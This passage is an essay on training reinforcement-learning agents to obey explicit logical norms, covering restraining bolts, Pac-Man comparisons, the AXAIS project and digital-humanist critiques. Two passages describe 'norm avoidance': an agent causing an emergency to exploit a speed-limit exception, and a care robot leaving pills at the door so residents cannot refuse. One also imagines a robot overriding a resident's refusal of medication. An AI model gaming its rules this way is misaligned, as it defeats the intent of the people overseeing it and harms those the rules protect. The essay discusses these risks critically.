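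*OFTEN-DEEPRL* (Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ECAI conference, extended this to deep learning. The solver plans lawful behaviour, and the researchers then fine-tune the neural network on the plans, which Lopez-Miguel describes as learning from demonstrations. Under a restraining bolt, by contrast, an agent has to discover lawful behaviour by making mistakes and being penalised for them. Ciabattoni isn't an author of either paper, but she co-advised Schmitt's thesis (2025), which combines reinforcement learning with answer set planning in FrozenLake, a simple grid game.

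Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler compared their Pac-Man results with those that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had reported:

| Method | Norm | Games won | Average score | Violations per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy fixes | Vegan | 88% | 793 | 0.19 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | Vegan | 89% | 825 | 0.06 |
| Restraining bolts, DQN | Vegan | 93% | 869 | 0.009 |
| Restraining bolts, PPO | Vegan | 89% | 839 | 0.005 |
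| Policy fixes | Vegetarian | 74% | 900 | 0.05 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | Vegetarian | 88% | 1,139 | 0.03 |
| Restraining bolts, DQN | Vegetarian | 90% | 1,214 | 0.053 |
| Restraining bolts, PPO | Vegetarian | 88% | 963 | 0.024 |

Fine-tuning on the plans clearly improved on policy fixes alone. It cut violations of the vegan norm by about two-thirds, and under the vegetarian norm it raised the share of games won from 74% to 88%. Restraining bolts did better still on the vegan norm. On the vegetarian norm, neither approach was clearly better: the DQN agents scored more than OFTEN-DEEPRL but broke the norm more often, and the PPO agents did the reverse.

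The comparison isn't quite even, because the agents with restraining bolts had more training experience, but each training step is considerably slower with the planning methods, according to Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler. The planning methods also need an abstract model of the environment, written in advance. They handle only norms that require something to stay true over a period, so they can't express a duty to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points. Restraining bolts need no such model and cover deadlines, exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations.

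### From ghosts to pedestrians

Both lines of work are still far from use at a real pedestrian crossing. In Pac-Man, the program can detect with certainty when the player has eaten a ghost. A car would have to recognise a pedestrian from camera images, and Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler acknowledge that recognition errors would lead to undeserved penalties or unpunished violations. They leave driving, which involves many more norms, to future work.

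An agent may also learn to get around its norms. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Luxembourg, calls this "norm avoidance" and regards it as a serious concern for norm-following agents in general. For example, if a speed limit has an exception for emergencies, an agent might learn to cause an emergency so that it can drive faster. It would then break no norm as written, so a penalty for violations would never apply. Alcaraz also found that people often have to write the norms by hand, and that the reasons for exceptions can be even harder to write down than the norms. To translate a real traffic code, AXAIS would have to capture those reasons too.

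## Does explicit logic make AI human-centred?

The merchant obeys its norms on a small grid, but that alone doesn't show that logic serves people. Showing this requires an argument that neither Ciabattoni nor the description of AXAIS sets out in full. Some of its steps come from them, and the others are a reconstruction.

| Step | Who states it |
|---|---|
| 1. AI systems should obey the norms of the societies they act in. | Ciabattoni and the AXAIS description |
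| 2. People can read, dispute and change norms written as formulas. | Reconstruction, although Ciabattoni says that users can re-rank norms |
| 3. The formulas keep the meaning of the original norms. | Reconstruction; the AXAIS description promises a "clear meaning", which might not be the original one |
| 4. An agent trained on the formulas obeys them and can explain why. | Ciabattoni on obedience; the AXAIS description on explanation, as an aim |
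| 5. Such AI therefore serves human-centred technology. | Reconstruction |

In their 2025 Robohub article on restraining bolts, Ciabattoni and Neufeld wrote that agents must comply with the norms that "structure human society", and the WWTF's project description calls such compliance imperative. VCLA's *WWTF-Funding for project AXAIS* (2024) makes the same case in the team's own words. The phrase "human-centered" comes from TU Wien Informatics, which uses it to describe the funding call, not AXAIS.

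### Whose norms?

Few people would object to a car that stops for pedestrians. Ciabattoni and Neufeld argue that safety rules alone aren't enough, because a car might avoid every collision and still drive so rudely that other drivers react dangerously. But some social norms are unjust, and an agent that obeyed them would not serve the people they harm. A defender could answer that human rights should rank above local custom. Designers can put the rules in any order with ordered restraining bolts, but someone still has to choose that order. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, point out that members of the same society may want different rules to come first.

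In Kurier in 2023, Ciabattoni left the choice of norms to ethicists, lawyers, philosophers and practitioners. This is reasonable, since a logician has no special authority on how a robot should treat a patient. Tennant and colleagues also leave the question of who decides outside the scope of their paper. But the manifesto calls for the disciplines to work together, and a strict division of labour could isolate them from one another.

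Ciabattoni works with philosophers, including Horty, who is a partner in AXAIS. They and their colleagues reported on a week-long seminar in April 2023 about agents that follow legal, ethical and social norms. Such cooperation is necessary because the people who implement a norm also partly decide what it requires. If an ethicist chooses the norm "don't endanger cyclists", for example, whoever writes the formula still decides how much risk a cyclist bears when it is uncertain whether one is beside the car.

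Ciabattoni's list also leaves out the general public, which is a larger gap. TU Wien's plain-language manifesto says the rules for AI should be shaped by public debate, "not only in expert circles". In *Fragile Humans, Powerful Machines*, a talk for the initiative's 2026 summer school, Erich Prem argued that ethics can guide a design but doesn't lead to a single correct one. He therefore described design as a continuous democratic process.

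A good reply for laws is that elected politicians are accountable for the traffic code, so a team that translates it faithfully adopts the result of a public process. This reply is much weaker for ethics and good manners, which TAIGER also covers, because no parliament votes on them.

### Who can read a formula?

Neufeld and colleagues write the breach of the merchant's deadline as

♢(at home ∧ (¬at market U sundown)).

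The formula means that at some point the merchant is at home and then doesn't reach the market before sundown. To understand it, a reader must know that ♢ means "eventually", that U means "until", and that the formula describes the breach, not the duty. Most citizens couldn't dispute such a formula or notice a missing symbol.

Most citizens don't read statutes either, but they benefit when lawyers, journalists and courts do. Tennant and colleagues argue that clear rules make it easier for regulators to oversee AI systems and impose penalties. A few skilled readers may be enough if they are independent of the developer and can see the formulas. Logic doesn't guarantee them access, because a company can keep its formulas as secret as the rest of its code. The manifesto's complaint about hidden choices would then apply to the norms too.

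Plain language is a serious alternative to formal logic. Tennant and colleagues describe "Model Specs", in which developers tell a language model in ordinary words to follow rules such as protecting people's privacy. Anyone can read such a rule and object to it, but nobody can tell from the words how the model will apply "privacy" in a particular case. A formula is harder to read but leaves less room for interpretation. Developers could publish a plain version beside each formula, but citizens would then have to trust someone else's judgment that the two match.

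### What translation can lose

Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that no formula in the temporal logic they use faithfully models an obligation. Instead, they describe the breach and attach a penalty to it. This blurs the difference between a fine, which punishes wrongdoing, and a toll, which doesn't, because both would simply lower the agent's score.

This makes little difference to behaviour if the penalties are high enough, but it matters for explanations, because "the penalty would have been worse than the detour" is a poor reason for respecting somebody's rights.

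Ordinary language is also hard to translate into logic. Traffic rules are often ambiguous and rely on background knowledge, according to *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026). Language models that translate such rules often make syntax errors or leave out part of the meaning, unless a person simplifies the text first. The paper offers a four-stage prompt that guides a model towards code in Prolog, a logic programming language, but it reports that there is not yet a fully automated way to turn raw traffic rules into usable logic. AXAIS aims to build one. Omissions are more dangerous than syntax errors, because software will usually reject a formula with a syntax error but will run one with a missing exception, which only somebody who knows the law is likely to notice.

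Even an accurate translation of a rule into logic can miss its point. A car that stops just short of a pedestrian has obeyed the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian". In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz argue that the spirit of a norm often eludes rigid interpretation, and that neither logic-based nor data-based approaches have dealt with this. But they also think that it can be critical to make the spirit explicit, and that data alone are inadequate. Their objection is therefore a reason to write better norms rather than to stop writing them.

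Written norms can also cover situations missing from the data. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) describes a model that learns from law-abiding drivers at a crossing with a traffic light. The drivers enter only on green, with no pedestrian within three metres and no emergency vehicle. Roughly 81 situations never occur in these examples, so an expert also gives the model one rule, which extends to situations the drivers never met.

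Traffic is a fairly easy subject, however. In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Luke Munn (2022) argues that turning contested social concepts into technical rules may be difficult or even impossible. Technical work on privacy, for example, adopts one understanding of privacy and one way of responding to it. A rule that a robot must treat patients with dignity would raise the same problem. The best reply is that a formula at least makes the choice visible. If a developer publishes a rule that defines dignity as knocking before entering, patients can object that it leaves out almost everything they care about.

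An earlier project by Ciabattoni suggests how to do such translation well. TU Wien's *Indian Sacred Texts and the Logic of Computer Ethics* recounts how her team worked with the Sanskritist Elisa Freschi on the Vedas, which describe a sacrifice for killing one's enemies but also forbid harming any living being. In the seventh century, the philosopher Prabhākara argued that there was no contradiction, and scholars disputed his reasoning for centuries. The team translated the rules into formulas and proved that his conclusion followed. The proof can't show that the formulas are faithful to the Sanskrit, so someone who reads Sanskrit has to check them. Translating a traffic code or a hospital's rules would also need someone who understands the original, however good automatic translation becomes.

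### Obeying and explaining

The guarantee of obedience applies only to agents that have learned optimal behaviour, and some of the Pac-Man agents fell far short of that. Explanation has been tested even less, since the merchant experiments measured what the agent did and produced no explanations.

The method does provide a basis for explaining decisions. The merchant keeps a separate estimate of future violations for each norm, so an engineer could work out which norm changed a decision. Suppose the merchant expects to earn 10 points more on one road than on another, but also expects to commit one violation there, with a penalty of 15. The penalty explains why the merchant took the other road, and this explanation comes from the calculation that produced the choice. It doesn't explain why the merchant expects a violation on the first road, and if a neural network produced that estimate, an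 engineer may not be able to find out. Ciabattoni also has a separate project, "Logical methods for Deontic Explanations", with Leendert van der Torre and Christian Strasser.

The most capable agents of 2026 run on large language models, whereas TAIGER's published experiments use game agents such as merchants and Pac-Man players. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026), a TU Wien thesis on restraining bolts, also concentrates on reinforcement learning. AXAIS uses language models to acquire the norms, but not as the agents that must obey them.

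The methods might still apply to language models, because developers also train them with rewards. Tennant and colleagues discuss cases in which researchers combined explicit moral principles with language-model agents, through written instructions or rewards based on moral philosophy. A restraining bolt would also need labels. The merchant's world comes with labels such as "at danger", but an agent that answers a clinic's emails would need something to judge whether a message reveals private information. That would probably be another language model, whose opaque judgement would determine when the clearly written norm applies.

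### A care robot without supervision

Ciabattoni told Kurier that norm-following is "particularly crucial, but also particularly difficult" for agents meant to act without human supervision, such as self-driving cars and care robots. According to the plain-language manifesto, humans should stay in charge in several areas, including healthcare.

Suppose a robot brings a nursing-home resident some pills, and the resident refuses them. The robot has one norm to make sure that residents take their medicine and another to respect a refusal. An optimal robot would override the refusal whenever this prevented a missed dose if the medicine norm ranked first, but would leave if the refusal norm did. The ranking therefore determines whether the resident can refuse treatment, and the designer may have set it long before the resident moved in. Allowing trade-offs between norms, as the later Pac-Man work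 does, isn't obviously better, because a robot that overrode a few refusals to prevent many missed doses would be treating the right to refuse as negotiable.

On one reading, the research conflicts with the manifesto, which requires humans to make such decisions. Giving a robot good norms doesn't meet that requirement. TU Wien's article on the Vedas ends by suggesting, in its own words and not in a quotation from Ciabattoni, that machine decisions may even prove more ethical than human ones. If the manifesto is right that it matters who decides, more ethical decisions wouldn't be enough.

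The same article suggests that logic could help a self-driving car choose whom to harm in an unavoidable crash. Prem's slides quote a German government ethics commission that took nearly the opposite view in 2017. It held that a genuine choice between one life and another depends on the specific situation, and that nobody can program it in a way that is beyond ethical question.

The two are compatible if a decision that people made in advance counts as human. Ciabattoni and four co-authors have studied the distinction between what a designer has explicitly allowed and what a system infers to be allowed, according to TU Wien's *Student Best Paper Award at PRIMA 2025*. A nursing home could use this distinction to forbid its robot to touch a resident without an explicit allowance, so that the robot never acted on a permission that no person had considered. But counting decisions made in advance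 as human is too broad as a general defence. People write all software, so every automated decision would count as human and the manifesto's principle would rule out nothing.

A better way to reconcile them is to give the robot a norm that hands the decision to a person: O(call the nurse | the resident refuses). If the robot doesn't reach a nurse, a contrary-to-duty obligation could require it to leave the pills and record the refusal. Explicit logic would then help enforce the manifesto. The robot could still fetch water by itself, but it would be supervised where rights are at stake.

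This solution depends on conditions that logic can't provide. The robot has to recognise a refusal, even when a resident with dementia refuses only by turning away. The nurse needs enough time to disagree with the robot, since somebody who approves hundreds of requests a night isn't really deciding. The robot might also learn to avoid the norm in the way Alcaraz warns about, by leaving pills at the door so that nobody has a chance to refuse. If a resident is falling, there is no time to call anyone. The manifesto's original wording makes no exception for emergencies, but a sensible reading would let the robot catch the resident.

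The norms also depend on what the designers think care is. Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, argue that designers should decide this first and then build software consistent with their answer. If care means delivering every dose, overriding the resident can look like good care. Prem ranks digital systems by how far they enforce rules on people rather than leave decisions to them, and gives e-scooters that control their riders' speed as an example of enforcement. A robot that obeys all its norms could still be at the coercive end of that scale.

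### Principles without teeth

Some critics doubt that digital humanism is a useful standard. In *Principles of digital humanism*, Prem (2024) writes as a participant in the movement but finds its response "not yet fully convincing". The movement offers few technological alternatives, and developers can't yet use it directly as a guide to building systems. Ciabattoni's work could help fill that gap because it turns a demand for accountable software into a method that engineers can test.

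Prem also warns against treating AI ethics in isolation, because technical fixes can distract from questions of power and democracy. The nursing home's managers, for example, may have bought the robot so they could employ fewer nurses at night. If so, no ranking of the robot's norms will give a lonely resident someone to talk to or a say in the purchase.

Prem also sees a paradox in digital humanism. Computing is an attempt to explain everything, including living beings, through numbers and rules, while humanists insist that people are different from machines. Writing ethics as formulas needn't make this paradox worse. A statute book is also a set of rules, and nobody concludes from it that citizens are machines. The formulas describe what a robot must do, and they needn't fully explain why people matter.

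Munn is harsher, calling ethical principles for AI meaningless because their terms are contested, isolated because the industry and its training courses largely ignore ethics, and toothless because breaking them has no consequences. Munn mainly targets corporate and government guidelines, but the manifesto is also a list of principles with no means of enforcement. The initiative took the criticism seriously enough to host a discussion between Munn and Prem in December 2022. TU Wien DIGHUM's announcement, *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022), asks whether tools and algorithms will be the solution or "completely new pathways" are necessary.

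Principles needn't stay as vague as Munn suggests. A guideline can require a company to choose a definition of fairness, publish it and test its system against it. Ciabattoni's approach also partly answers Munn's charge that principles are isolated from practice. Munn cites a study in which telling software developers to consider a professional code of ethics had no discernible effect on their decisions. A norm built into an agent's training doesn't rely on developers remembering a code of ethics, although somebody must still choose to build it in.

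The charge that AI principles are toothless is harder to answer. Munn quotes the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who says there are "no tangible penalties" for violating them. Ciabattoni and Neufeld say that violations carry "tangible penalties" under their method, but these are points that an agent loses during training, and the company that sells the agent pays nothing. Munn wants auditing backed by fines, lawsuits and bans, and explicit norms could make the auditing easier. With the formula and a reliable log, an inspector could count how often the robot had overridden a refusal. Compensating the resident and fining the company would still require a law and a court.
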